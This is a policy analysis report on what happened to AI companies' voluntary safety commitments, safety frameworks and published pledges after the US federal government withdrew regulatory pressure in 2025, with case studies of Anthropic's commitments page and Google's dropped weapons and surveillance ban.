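# What happened to voluntary AI safeguards after US federal regulatory pressure receded in 2025

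## The federal threat before 2025 and how it receded

Voluntary AI safeguards are precautions that AI developers take without being legally required to. A company may test whether a new model would help someone build a biological weapon, publish the results, guard the model's files against theft, or promise to hold back a release until protections are ready. Since 2023, OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and other large developers have made written promises to take such precautions, many of them to governments.

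Why they did so is disputed. One explanation is the companies' own judgement of the risks. Another is regulatory threat, meaning a company's expectation that government will impose binding rules or penalties if voluntary action falls short. Until 2025 the two were hard to tell apart in the United States, because the companies made their promises to an administration that was openly planning to regulate them. On 20 January 2025, President Donald Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, his predecessor's main instrument on AI, and for over a year the federal government signalled that it would not regulate AI developers for safety. How the companies treated their promises after that date is evidence of why they had made them. The strength of that evidence depends on how great the threat had been and how much it receded.

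### What Washington could require

Before 2025 the United States had no broad law on AI. Passing one was up to Congress (Fortune, 2024). President Joe Biden instead used executive orders, which direct federal agencies and can bind private companies only where an existing statute gives the president that power.

Biden signed Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2023), on 30 October 2023. It dealt mostly with the government's own use of AI and with technical standards, but Section 4.2 set reporting requirements for developers. These relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era statute that lets the president demand information from industry for national defence. The order told the Secretary of Commerce to make companies report their current and planned training runs and the security around them. Companies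 also had to report who held a model's weights (the numerical parameters that determine its outputs), how they protected those weights, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers act as adversaries to find a model's flaws and dangerous abilities. Anyone who owned a very large computing cluster had to report its location and total power.

The duty applied to "dual-use foundation models". The order defined these as broadly trained models with at least tens of billions of parameters that perform well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks posing a serious risk to security. Its examples were helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, automating cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. Because nobody can test a model for these abilities before it exists, the order also set thresholds based on computing power. Until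 Commerce wrote its own conditions, the duty covered any model whose training used more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, or more than 10<sup>23</sup> if the training data were mainly biological sequences. The threshold for clusters was a theoretical capacity of 10<sup>20</sup> operations per second. A cluster of that size running at full capacity would take between 11 and 12 days to perform 10<sup>26</sup> operations.

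The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a reporting rule on 11 September 2024, published in the Federal Register as *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024). In it, the bureau judged that the model threshold exceeded "all or virtually all" models then in use, and counted between zero and 15 companies above the thresholds for models and clusters. It had already sent those it identified a mandatory survey on 26 January 2024. Under the rule, companies would have had to notify the bureau every quarter of any training run or cluster above the thresholds that they planned for the next six months. They would then have had 30 days to answer the bureau's questions. A company with nothing new to report would have had to confirm this for seven more quarters before it could stop. Comments closed on 11 October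 2024, less than four weeks before the presidential election, and the bureau never finished the rule.

These duties only required companies to report information. Section 4.2 did not make them pass a test, delay a release or publish anything, and the Defense Production Act kept their reports confidential. Even the testing duty was weak. Until the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the government's measurement laboratory, issued guidance on red-teaming, a company had to report the results of any tests it had conducted on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, influence operations and self-replication, so a developer that had run few such tests would have had little to report.

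The order's legal basis was also open to challenge. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre at George Mason University, argued in a brief that earlier presidents had used the Defense Production Act for tangible supply and production crises, and that Biden lacked the statutory authority for parts of his order. The investor Marc Andreessen, a Meta board member, objected to government scrutiny based on a count of calculations. Binding federal regulation before 2025 therefore amounted to confidential reporting by a handful of firms, under a contested reading of a 1950 statute. Any fear AI developers had of Washington was mostly about what it might do next.

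### What Washington only asked for

Companies that signed the White House commitments had clear notice that the administration intended to follow them with binding rules. It announced the commitments, eight voluntary pledges on safety, security and public trust, in July 2023, three months before the order. The accompanying White House text, *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), called them "only a first step in developing and enforcing binding obligations". When more companies signed that September, the White House described the pledges as a "bridge to government action" and announced that an executive order was on its way.

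The signatories agreed to red-team their models internally and externally, to share information about risks with one another and with governments, to protect unreleased weights, and to reward outsiders who find flaws. They also agreed to make AI-generated audio and images identifiable, to publish reports on their models, to study AI's risks to society, and to build AI that helps with problems such as cancer and climate change. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed in July 2023. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI followed in September, and Apple in July 2024.

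The pledges' scope is less clear than the list suggests. Where the July text mentioned particular models, it applied only to those "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", with GPT-4 and Claude 2 among the examples of that frontier. If "current" meant July 2023, the pledge soon covered every flagship model. If the frontier moved with each new release, a company could release the second most powerful model in the world without having to publish a report on it. The September version, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments*, instead covered any model more powerful than the best one its own maker had produced. This brought in new flagship models from companies trailing the leader, but left out cheaper or smaller models released after a flagship. The September text also left unclear whether the July signatories had accepted the new wording. Whether a company broke its pledge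 to publish a report can therefore depend on which reading one adopts.

In both versions, the companies said they intended the commitments to "remain in effect until regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force". The pledges were older than Executive Order 14110 and did not depend on it, so revoking the order did not end them, as Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) confirm in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* Because only new regulation would end the pledges, a government that gave up on regulating prolonged them, at least on paper. But a statement of what companies "intend" is weaker than a promise, and, as Wang and colleagues stress, the White House had set up no mechanism to monitor the commitments, and voluntary measures carry no penalties. A company that quietly stopped keeping them risked little more than embarrassment.

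The pledge to publish reports is the easiest for outsiders to check. Companies usually keep it by publishing a model card, also called a system card, which accompanies a model and reports its abilities, limits and safety tests. Under the White House text, such a report should include the company's safety evaluations, significant performance limitations, effects on fairness and bias, and the results of adversarial testing. Companies could leave out details of dangerous capabilities that would be irresponsible to disclose. The text required a report for each significant new public release within scope but set no deadline, leaving unclear whether the report had to appear on the day of release or could come weeks later.

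A model card describes one finished model, while a safety framework is a company's published rules for testing its strongest models for dangerous abilities and for responding when it finds them. The company typically picks a few severe risks, such as help with biological weapons, sets a threshold of ability for each, and lists the protections that must be in place before it goes further with a model that reaches the threshold. Some frameworks contain a pause commitment, a promise to stop training or releasing a model if the required safeguards are not ready. The White House commitments did not ask for a safety framework. OpenAI adopted its own, the Preparedness Framework, in 2023, before any government had secured a general promise to publish one, which gives some support to those who credit the companies.

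That general promise came on 21 May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, when 16 companies from North America, Europe, Asia and the Middle East agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments (the Seoul commitments). The signatories included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI and China's Zhipu.ai, according to the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*. The companies promised the British and South Korean governments that they would publish safety frameworks by the next AI summit, in France in February 2025. The full text, reproduced in the policy archive AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), is more demanding than the White House list. In its framework, each company has to set thresholds at which a risk becomes intolerable, explain how it chose them, and lay out what it will do if a model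 reaches them. In the extreme case, the signatories committed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds.

The Seoul text also allows companies to change their approach as the science develops, but they must publish the changes and give their reasons. The signatories reaffirmed, almost item by item, the practices on the White House list, including public reports on their models. After May 2024, an American developer that had signed both documents had therefore promised much the same conduct to the British and South Korean governments as to the US government, and no American president could release it from the promises made in Seoul. The deadline for the frameworks fell three weeks after the revocation, and the UK government was still adding names on 7 February 2025, according to the update history of *Frontier AI Safety Commitments,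 AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

### The retreat, from campaign promise to legislative proposal

The revocation was foreseeable because Trump had campaigned on it. At a rally in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, in December 2023, when the order was about a month old, he promised to cancel it "on day one", as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Trump vows to cancel Biden executive order on AI*. The Republican platform of July 2024 repeated the promise and called the order "dangerous". Not everyone expected a sharp change in policy. Aaron Cooper of BSA, a software trade association, told Fortune that summer that there was "a lot of similarity" between the Trump and Biden approaches to AI. But after Trump won in November, with Republicans about to lead Congress, the order had only weeks left. The Washington Times (2024) noted that he had by then been promising to repeal it for nearly a year.

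Within hours of taking office, Trump kept his promise to revoke Executive Order 14110, Biden's order on AI. The White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025) listed it fifty-ninth among 78 revoked orders and memoranda, but set out no AI policy. A new policy came three days later in Executive Order 14179, published in the Federal Register as *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025). It made "global AI dominance" the aim and told officials to review everything agencies had done under the Biden order. Agencies were to suspend, revise or rescind any actions that conflicted with that aim, and to grant exemptions where they could not do so immediately. The order also called for an AI action plan within 180 days.

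By then there was less to undo than the rhetoric implied. O'Brien and Parvini (2025), in *Trump signs executive order to cull Biden AI policies*, reported for the Associated Press that agencies had finished most of the studies and guidance the Biden order demanded. The one major piece still running, they wrote, was the requirement that companies share details of their most powerful models before release. The administration called the order's requirements "unnecessarily burdensome". Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist who had worked on AI policy in the Biden White House, expected the reversal to embolden companies to pause safety measures and resist working with government safety institutes. He told the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, that the industry had long argued it could adopt good practice voluntarily, and that the country was now in "a live experiment" on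 whether that was true.

In June 2025, as part of the federal retreat, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the AI Safety Institute, which tests AI models, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained of regulation "under the guise of national security" and said the centre would guard against "burdensome" foreign rules on American technology. But CAISI stayed inside NIST, and its mandate still included voluntary agreements with developers and evaluations of AI abilities that might endanger national security, with priority given to cyberattacks, biosecurity and chemical weapons.

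The administration's allies then tried to stop the states from regulating as well. A provision in the Republican budget bill would have imposed a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation by making access to a $42 billion broadband programme conditional on compliance. Trump's technology advisers Michael Kratsios and David Sacks supported it, and it was the top priority of Microsoft, Meta and other large technology companies, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump's Tax Bill* (2025). The Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote* lists 17 Republican governors and 40 state attorneys general among the opponents. On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99-1 to remove the moratorium. This left the states free to write their own rules, and some did.

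Later that month the White House published *America's AI Action Plan*, which Executive Order 14179 had called for. According to the National Governors Association's *The White House National Legislative Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, the plan treats AI as a matter of national competitiveness and emphasises innovation and infrastructure.

With Congress unwilling to block state AI laws, Trump turned to the executive branch. On 11 December 2025 he signed an order declaring that American AI companies "must be free to innovate without cumbersome regulation" (Federal Register, 2025). It directed the Attorney General to set up a task force within 30 days to challenge state AI laws in court. It also gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to list the states' "onerous" laws, and states with such laws stood to lose part of their remaining broadband money. The order did not itself strike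 down any state law, since a president cannot do that by decree. But it also directed the Federal Communications Commission to consider a federal reporting and disclosure standard for AI models, which would override conflicting state laws. A company could conclude that Washington might yet require some disclosure, though probably to displace stricter state requirements.

The December order also commissioned proposals for Congress, which the White House released on 20 March 2026 as the non-binding National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence. The four-page framework made 27 recommendations, according to DHInsights' *White House AI plan sets up clash in Congress* (2026), and would have left oversight to existing agencies. Its central request, quoted in eWeek's *Trump Releases Federal AI Blueprint to Shape US Tech Policy*, was for a "minimally burdensome national standard" in place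 of "fifty discordant ones". In *White House Releases a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, the lawyers Crossan, Franco and Serafino (2026) write that the framework listed child safety among its priorities and warned Congress against vague standards and open-ended liability. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican, had circulated a draft bill two days earlier that largely shared the White House's priorities, but the law firm Alston & Bird found notable differences in how it treated the liability of AI developers.

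### What stopped in law and what became less likely

The legal effect of all this on AI developers was narrow.

| Federal or international measure | Force before 20 January 2025 | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Reports to Commerce on training runs, weights and test results | Binding | Ended with the order |
| Quarterly reporting rule | Proposed only | Work halted; the rule never took effect |
| Guidance and studies that agencies had completed | Mostly advisory | Stayed in place unless an agency replaced them |
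| White House commitments | Voluntary | No change |
| Seoul commitments | Voluntary | No change |
| Federal testing of models by agreement | Voluntary | Continued, under the name CAISI from June 2025 |

The measures that ended on 20 January 2025 had never required companies to publish anything, and federal law had not required model cards or safety frameworks. If the revocation weakened those documents, it did so by changing what companies expected.

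The change in developers' expectations is harder to date than the change in law. Under Biden, a developer could reasonably expect a finished reporting rule, thresholds that Commerce would keep revising, and perhaps a statute with penalties. By early 2026, the White House was asking Congress for as little regulation as possible, and a federal safety law had become a remote prospect. But the threat had begun to recede well before the revocation, and a company that took the polls seriously might have started discounting it in mid-2024. A company that weakened a safeguard in December 2024 may therefore have been responding to the receding threat, even though it acted before the revocation.

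The threat did not disappear entirely. Any president can revoke an executive order, so a developer planning for the 2030s had reason to maintain its safeguards for the next administration. State legislatures and the European Union kept making binding rules throughout. The federal lull was also fairly short. In June 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which revived some of the tasks in the Biden order he had revoked. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, the new order aimed to expand voluntary national security oversight of advanced models without formal licensing.

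## What each explanation predicts

By early 2025 AI developers had good reason to expect less regulation from Washington than they had a year earlier. Whether we should expect this to have changed their behaviour depends on why they adopted their safeguards and how much keeping them was a competitive disadvantage. The threat explanation is that developers acted to head off regulation. The company explanation is that they acted on their own beliefs about risk, or to protect their reputations. The competition explanation is that, whatever their original motives, they keep safeguards only while doing so puts them at little disadvantage to competitors.

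### Threat, belief and competition

Economists developed a version of the threat explanation long before AI safety frameworks existed. *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) models firms that restrain themselves so that consumers do not push for a law. Since political action takes time and money, a voluntary restraint can be enough to dissuade consumers from pursuing it. The paper tests the idea on releases of toxic chemicals, using membership of conservation groups as a measure of how likely regulation was. Firms cut their releases where membership was higher. But a place with more conservationists probably also has more customers and employees who dislike pollution, so the firms may have been protecting their reputations.

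If AI companies adopted safeguards to head off regulation, they should have cut back once the federal threat receded, starting with whatever they had done mainly to satisfy officials. They should also have restored some of what they had cut when federal pressure returned in 2026. Both predictions weaken if the companies feared other regulators too. *Inventing Equal Opportunity*, by the sociologist Frank Dobbin (2009), describes a similar situation in American employment law, where courts, agencies and states could all reinterpret the rules against discrimination. Executives tried to anticipate where the law would move next, and the uncertainty led many firms to build elaborate compliance programmes, while others did nothing. Firms in France, which did not expect such reinterpretation, built no comparable programmes. An AI developer in 2025 still had to think about California, the European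 Union and the next president, so it could have kept its safeguards out of fear of regulation even with a friendly White House.

The way two leading developers are organised gives the company explanation some support. OpenAI and Anthropic raise billions of dollars from profit-seeking investors, yet *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (Fried and Reiter, 2026) shows that both let self-appointed individuals override those investors and decide how much profit to sacrifice for the good of humanity. These individuals can pay for safeguards that no law requires, though they may choose not to. A good reputation can also be profitable. According to Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*, some self-regulation schemes in other American industries seem to let firms show potential buyers that their production systems are superior.

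If companies acted out of belief or for the sake of their reputation, the revocation should have made little difference. The two motives can lead to different choices about precautions that outsiders cannot see. A company that fears the theft of its model weights will guard them even if no one is watching, but one that cares only about its image might not. A company that relaxes a test because its research has shown the danger to be smaller than it had thought is still acting on its own judgement, so loosening alone does not refute the company explanation.

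The competition explanation concerns why safeguards last, and is compatible with any reason for adopting them. A developer that delays a release for more testing may lose customers to a rival that does not. Gallagher reports in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, defended loosening its framework in 2026 by saying that competitors were "blazing ahead". Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original framework, said it had created enormous pressure to declare that models lacked dangerous abilities, because finding such abilities could force a slowdown. Both men were explaining their own company's decision, and blaming rivals is more comfortable than admitting to having changed their minds. Their accounts are good evidence that Anthropic felt the pressure, but weaker evidence that the pressure caused the decision.

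Theory suggests that voluntary commitments can hold while developers race each other if someone punishes those who break them. Han and Lenaerts (2021), in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, used evolutionary game theory, which studies how strategies spread as participants copy the most successful ones. They found that voluntary commitments led to socially beneficial outcomes in every short-term race scenario they considered, as long as other developers or an institution imposed sanctions, which the White House commitments did not include.

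The competition explanation predicts that companies would give up slow and expensive safeguards first and keep those that take little time or money, such as publishing a document. The timing would follow rivals' releases more closely than events in Washington. Companies would also add competitor clauses to their safety frameworks. These clauses let a company relax a safeguard, or make a pause conditional, depending on what rivals do. Anthropic's safety framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), has an appendix on commitments related to competitors. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) reviewed twelve companies' frameworks, found that several measured risk relative to competitors, and warned that this could weaken standards across the industry.

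The regulatory and competitive explanations are hard to separate because a law also binds a company's rivals. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) presents a model with two firms, one that builds a general-purpose AI system and one that adapts it for a particular use. In some cases, minimum safety standards for both make the technology safer and leave both firms better off, because each can invest in safety knowing that the other must as well. (A standard that is too weak can make the technology less safe than it would be with no standard.) A company that sincerely wanted safeguards might therefore drop them once it no longer expected a law to hold its rivals to the same standard. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) describes AI developers as facing both market incentives to follow a rival that lowers its standards and weaker federal constraint after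 January 2025. A loosening of safeguards after that date therefore fits either explanation.

### Two forecasts

In July 2024, four months before the election, Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht predicted that safety frameworks on their own "can and will easily be discarded once they become inconvenient". As Gallagher recounts their argument, the investors and computing providers who fund billion-dollar training runs will not tolerate commitments that reduce their returns, so even a company founded out of concern for safety has to act like a profit maximiser to stay at the frontier.

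This forecast is about competition and did not depend on who won the election. If companies did discard their frameworks, Hermle and Leicht would be right, but that would not show that federal pressure had kept the frameworks in place. The forecast is also difficult to refute, because anyone can say that a surviving commitment has not become inconvenient yet. A fair test needs a commitment that clearly inconvenienced its company, for example by delaying a release.

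Nicol Turner Lee, director of the Center for Technology Innovation at the Brookings Institution, made her forecast between the election and the inauguration. In FedScoop's *Where Biden’s voluntary AI commitments go from here*, she predicted "less federal pressure for AI companies to act in the public interest" and said that safety would be deprioritised under Trump. She did not say who would deprioritise it. Her next remark was about the incoming administration's priorities, so she may have meant the government rather than the companies. In that case, her forecast would not test the threat explanation, because it could be right even if no company changed anything.

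Others disagreed about how much would change. Cobun Zweifel-Keegan, of the privacy association IAPP, told FedScoop that companies would probably keep investing in many of the areas the White House commitments covered, even if the commitments disappeared. Prem Trivedi, of the think tank New America, thought the commitments were too broad to be "game-changing", but expected the government to put much less pressure on companies to be open about their training data and the risks they had considered. Both could be right if companies kept testing their models but published less about it.

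### Why a safeguard can outlive its cause

Lock-in means that a safeguard survives after its original cause has gone, because dropping it would be costly or embarrassing. An AI developer that starts testing for biological risks to please the government has to hire specialists and build software, and may then advertise the results to customers. A few years later, those specialists have jobs to defend, and managers who want to end the testing must explain why to staff and journalists. If the company has used its safety practices to attract investors, it may also worry about being accused of misleading them.

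American employers provide a well-studied precedent. In the 1970s, active federal enforcement of vague anti-discrimination laws led employers to hire specialists, who designed equal opportunity and affirmative action programmes. The Reagan administration curtailed enforcement in the early 1980s, but the programmes survived. Kelly and Dobbin (1998), in *How Affirmative Action Became Diversity Management*, attribute this to the specialists, who supported the programmes inside their firms and now defended them as good for efficiency. According to Dobbin, human resources managers even forgot that many of these practices had become popular as equal opportunity measures. A manager asked in 1990 why the firm had such a programme might sincerely have cited productivity, although the programme had begun as a response to federal enforcement.

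There are two reasons to expect less lock-in at AI companies. First, employers had about a decade of active enforcement to build their programmes, while the White House commitments were only 18 months old at the revocation and the Seoul commitments only eight. Second, employers continued to face a legal threat. *Enforcement of Civil Rights Law in Private Workplaces* (Kalev and Dobbin, 2017) notes that, by some accounts, Reagan's deregulation affected administrative enforcement immediately but had weaker and slower effects on enforcement through the courts. Some of what looks like lock-in in the 1980s may therefore have been fear of lawsuits.

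If a company kept an AI safeguard after the federal retreat, it did not need constant federal pressure to do so, but this is weaker evidence about why it adopted the safeguard. Loosening a safeguard does not show that a company's original concern was insincere, because a company could adopt one out of conviction and later drop it because of competition.

### When to start counting and what to count

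Companies could foresee the revocation once Trump had won, so one could count changes from the election on 5 November 2024 or from the revocation on 20 January 2025. Starting at the election includes changes made between the two dates, but companies may have drafted some of those long before the vote. It makes sense to try both dates and distrust any conclusion that holds for only one.

Anthropic loosened its safety framework before Trump won the 2024 election. Version 2.0 is dated 15 October 2024, three weeks before the vote. Had the company published it a month later, it would have looked like a response to his victory. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) traced individual commitments through twelve framework revisions by seven companies, and found that in this one Anthropic weakened, removed or relocated 47 existing commitments and strengthened 10. Across all twelve revisions, 75% of the material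 changes to existing commitments were in the weakening direction. The exact figures are uncertain because language models did much of the coding and no second person coded independently. Version 2.0 was the only one of the twelve revisions completed before the election, so the sample can't show whether weakening became more common afterwards.

It also matters whether one measures a company's words (its pledges and framework), its conduct (how it tests and protects its models) or its disclosure (what it reports about them), because these can change separately. Stelling and colleagues point out that a company may do more internally than it publishes, or publish a promise and not keep it. They give the example of xAI, which released its Grok 4 model without a model card although it had promised in its framework to share evaluation results. Without independent audits, outsiders cannot judge from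 a company's promises and reports how carefully it tests and protects its models.

| Motive | Words | Conduct | Disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heading off regulation | Companies soften promises made to officials | They cut testing done mainly for officials | They publish less, or later |
| Belief about risk | Promises change when the evidence does | Precautions continue, even unseen ones | Reports continue where they help safety |
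| Reputation | Promises stay | Hidden precautions may lapse | Reports continue if customers notice them |
| Cost against competitors | Costly promises become conditional | Slow or expensive precautions go first | Reports continue if cheap and quick |

Changes in wording are the easiest to observe, but relying on company announcements would make the changes look more favourable than they are. Zhu found that companies' accounts of their revisions did not spell out 70% of weakenings, compared with 52% of strengthenings. Zhu draws no conclusion about intent, and the people who write the announcements may just be most eager to describe what is new.

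### How much a single case can prove

An example with invented numbers shows how much the surrounding conditions matter. Suppose a safeguard has a 0.4 probability of surviving the federal retreat if its company adopted it because of the threat, and 0.9 if the company adopted it for its own reasons. Under Bayes' rule, seeing it survive multiplies the odds in favour of the threat explanation by 0.4/0.9, or about 0.44. Someone who first thought the two explanations equally likely would now give the threat explanation a probability of about 31%.

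Now suppose other governments were still threatening to regulate, which raises the first figure from 0.4 to 0.8. The factor becomes 0.8/0.9, or 0.89, and the same person's estimate falls only from 50% to 47%. The safeguard's survival is then very weak evidence about why the company adopted it.

For a loosening, the calculation uses the probabilities that the safeguard does not survive, which are 0.6 and 0.1 with the original figures. A loosening therefore multiplies the odds for the threat explanation by six and raises its probability from 50% to 86%. But competition can also cause a loosening. If it eliminates half of the safeguards that would otherwise have survived, whatever the reason for their adoption, the probabilities of a loosening become 0.8 and 0.55. A loosening then multiplies the odds by only 1.45 and raises the probability of the threat explanation to 59%.

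| Assumption | Chance of survival, threat explanation | Chance of survival, company explanation | Factor if it survives | Factor if it is loosened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threat gone, no competition | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.44 | 6 |
| Other governments still threatening | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.89 | 2 |
| Competition halves survival | 0.2 | 0.45 | 0.44 | 1.45 |
| Both | 0.4 | 0.45 | 0.89 | 1.09 |

Competition that affects all safeguards equally halves the probability that a safeguard survives under both explanations, so survival remains as strong evidence as before. It mainly weakens the evidence from loosening. When competition is strong and other governments are still threatening regulation, as in the last row, neither outcome provides much evidence.

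More cases help only if they are independent. Five surviving safeguards with a factor of 0.44 each would multiply the odds for the threat explanation by about 0.02, which would nearly settle the question. With a factor of 0.89 each, they would multiply the odds by only 0.55. Both results overstate the evidence if the companies were copying one another or obeying the same foreign law.

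## Pledges removed from company websites

Within seven weeks of the revocation, two leading developers had removed promises from their websites. Google dropped its ban on AI for weapons and surveillance on 4 February 2025. On 5 March, news outlets reported that the Midas Project, which monitors AI companies' promises, had pointed out that the White House commitments had disappeared from Anthropic's site. At first sight, these removals are what the threat explanation predicts, although a company can delete a promise without changing its conduct.

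### Anthropic's White House commitments

Anthropic had collected its promises on one page only a few months earlier, three weeks after Trump won the election. Swift (2024), in *Anthropic publishes voluntary commitments hub in effort to spur standard-setting dialogue*, reported on 26 November 2024 that the page contained 72 promises from the previous 16 months, a period going back to the White House commitments of July 2023. Anthropic's policy chief said the effort could be the start of standard-setting for AI providers. The timing suggests that the company was not then eager to distance itself from Biden's AI policy.

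The text Anthropic later removed from its website included promises to share information about managing AI risks and to research bias and discrimination, according to People of Color in Tech's *Anthropic Quietly Removes Commitments To Tackle AI Bias And Discrimination From Website* (2025). Anthropic kept its pledges to combat AI-generated sexual abuse images, including some it had also made to the Biden White House.

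Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied to the Midas Project on X that "this isn't a change in substance". He wrote that Anthropic still followed the White House commitments and was working on a fix. People of Color in Tech took him to mean that the removal was unintentional, but his words leave that open, because a company might also reverse a deliberate edit after complaints.

The entry for the White House commitments was back on Anthropic's page by 28 August 2025. The version with that date lists eight sets of commitments (Anthropic, 2025). The White House commitments are fourth, after the G7's code of conduct for AI developers, the Seoul commitments and a separate Seoul pledge for businesses.

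An archived copy of the page has the same eight entries in the same order. It is marked as last updated on 19 November 2024 (Anthropic, 2024), but it describes the Anthropic Economic Index, a project on how AI affects work, as already under way. That project launched in February 2025 (Anthropic, 2026), so Anthropic had edited the page without changing its date, and the copy must come from between February and late August 2025. The text probably dates from the spring, because it still uses the name AI Safety Institute for the federal testing body, which Lutnick renamed in June. That could be just before the entry was deleted or some time after it was restored, so the copy can't narrow down when the entry returned.

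Removing the entry would not have required Anthropic to change its practices. Under most headings on the page, such as risk assessment or public reports, Anthropic names the commitments that the practice helps to fulfil. It repeatedly cites the G7 code and the two Seoul documents, but none of the three versions connects a practice to the 2023 White House commitments. In both 2025 versions, the White House commitments appear only in the list at the end. The July 2026 version connects some practices to newer commitments, including one from New Delhi.

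The work described in those pledges seems to have continued. In August 2025 and again in July 2026, Anthropic included discrimination among the risks it studies and described how it shares risk information with governments and other companies. In the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, where developers report how they manage AI risks, Anthropic refers readers to the bias evaluation results it publishes for its models. All of this is the company's own account, although outsiders can read the published results.

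Other changes to the same page mattered more to users than the missing entry did:

- In the archived copy, Anthropic promises that by default it does not train its models on users' prompts or on Claude's answers, even for people with free accounts. By July 2026 it was instead telling customers that they could opt out of training in their settings, which implies that it may use their conversations unless they refuse.
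- The archived copy describes a strict ban on activities related to political campaigns or elections. By August 2025 the description covered only "disruptive and deceptive activities related to elections".
- Anthropic at first promised a model card or an addendum with each new model, and by August 2025 with each new model family. The archived copy was inconsistent on this point, because another passage already limited model cards to new families.

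The Biden order had not required any of these three promises, and the easing of federal pressure does little to explain why Anthropic changed them. Competition is a more plausible reason for the first change, because conversations with users are valuable training data.

### Google's ban on weapons and surveillance

Google had removed a firmer promise from its AI Principles by 4 February 2025, and did not restore it. *Google drops pledge not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (Tiku and De Vynck, 2025) cites a copy from 30 January that still listed four "applications we will not pursue": weapons, surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms, technologies likely to cause overall harm, and technologies whose purpose contravenes international law and human rights.

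Google had adopted the ban under pressure from its employees. In 2018 it was supplying the Pentagon with AI to analyse drone footage, under a contract known as Project Maven. Kelleher (2018) reports in *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence* that thousands of employees signed a petition against the project in April and dozens resigned the following month. Google published its principles in June and let the contract lapse. Federal regulation of AI was not a serious prospect at the time, so the threat of regulation does not explain why Google adopted the ban.

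Even Google's 2018 principles allowed a lot of military work. Google said it would keep helping armed forces with cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue. It ruled out weapons and other technologies whose main purpose is to injure people, whatever their benefits. It weighed benefits against risks only for the vaguest of the four categories it restricted, technologies likely to cause overall harm.

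Google's 2025 principles extend the weighing of benefits against risks to all projects. The company now promises to assess whether a project's benefits "substantially outweigh potential risks" and to stay consistent with widely accepted principles of international law and human rights. International law permits many weapons and much surveillance, so Google could now approve some projects it would have had to refuse in 2024. The privacy group EPIC's *Google Rolls Back Responsible AI Principles* (2025) criticised the new language as vague and accused the company of breaking its promise.

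In Google's *Responsible AI*, Demis Hassabis, who heads the company's AI work, and James Manyika, a senior vice president, explained the change. They wrote that AI had become as pervasive as mobile phones, and that the G7 and the International Organization for Standardization had since published principles that companies could share. They also argued that democracies should lead in a global competition over AI, and that companies and governments with democratic values should work together on AI that "supports national security".

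This argument concerns rival countries, but Google also had commercial rivals. According to *Google Revises AI Principles Lifting Ban on Weapons and Surveillance Applications*, the 2018 pledge had set Google apart from Amazon and Microsoft, which compete with it to sell cloud computing. Google kept the pledge for more than six years even though these rivals did not share it. If competition explained the removal, Google would be expected to have dropped the pledge earlier, unless it cost the company little until governments began to buy advanced AI in quantity.

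The timing is suggestive because Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, had attended Trump's inauguration weeks earlier, as Fortune's *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025) pointed out. But Google announced the new principles alongside its sixth annual report on responsible AI, and published the next report the following February. Google may routinely update such documents in early February, which would explain the date but not the decision. In the later report, Google (2026) wrote that the revised principles continued to guide its work.

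On the same day that it dropped its ban on AI for weapons, Google published a new version of its safety framework, so it had not given up on such frameworks in general. Google said the new version added material on protecting models from theft and on the risk that an AI system might deliberately undermine human control.

There is no good public evidence on whether the new principles changed Google's practice. A spokesperson declined to answer specific questions from Tiku and De Vynck about weapons and surveillance, and Bloomberg's reporters got only a link to the blog post (Love, Solon and Alba, 2025, *Google nixes language on weapons in AI principles*). Better evidence would be a weapons or surveillance project that the old principles would have required Google to turn down. A new defence contract would not settle the matter, because those principles already allowed plenty of military work.

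### Military bans that companies relaxed under Biden

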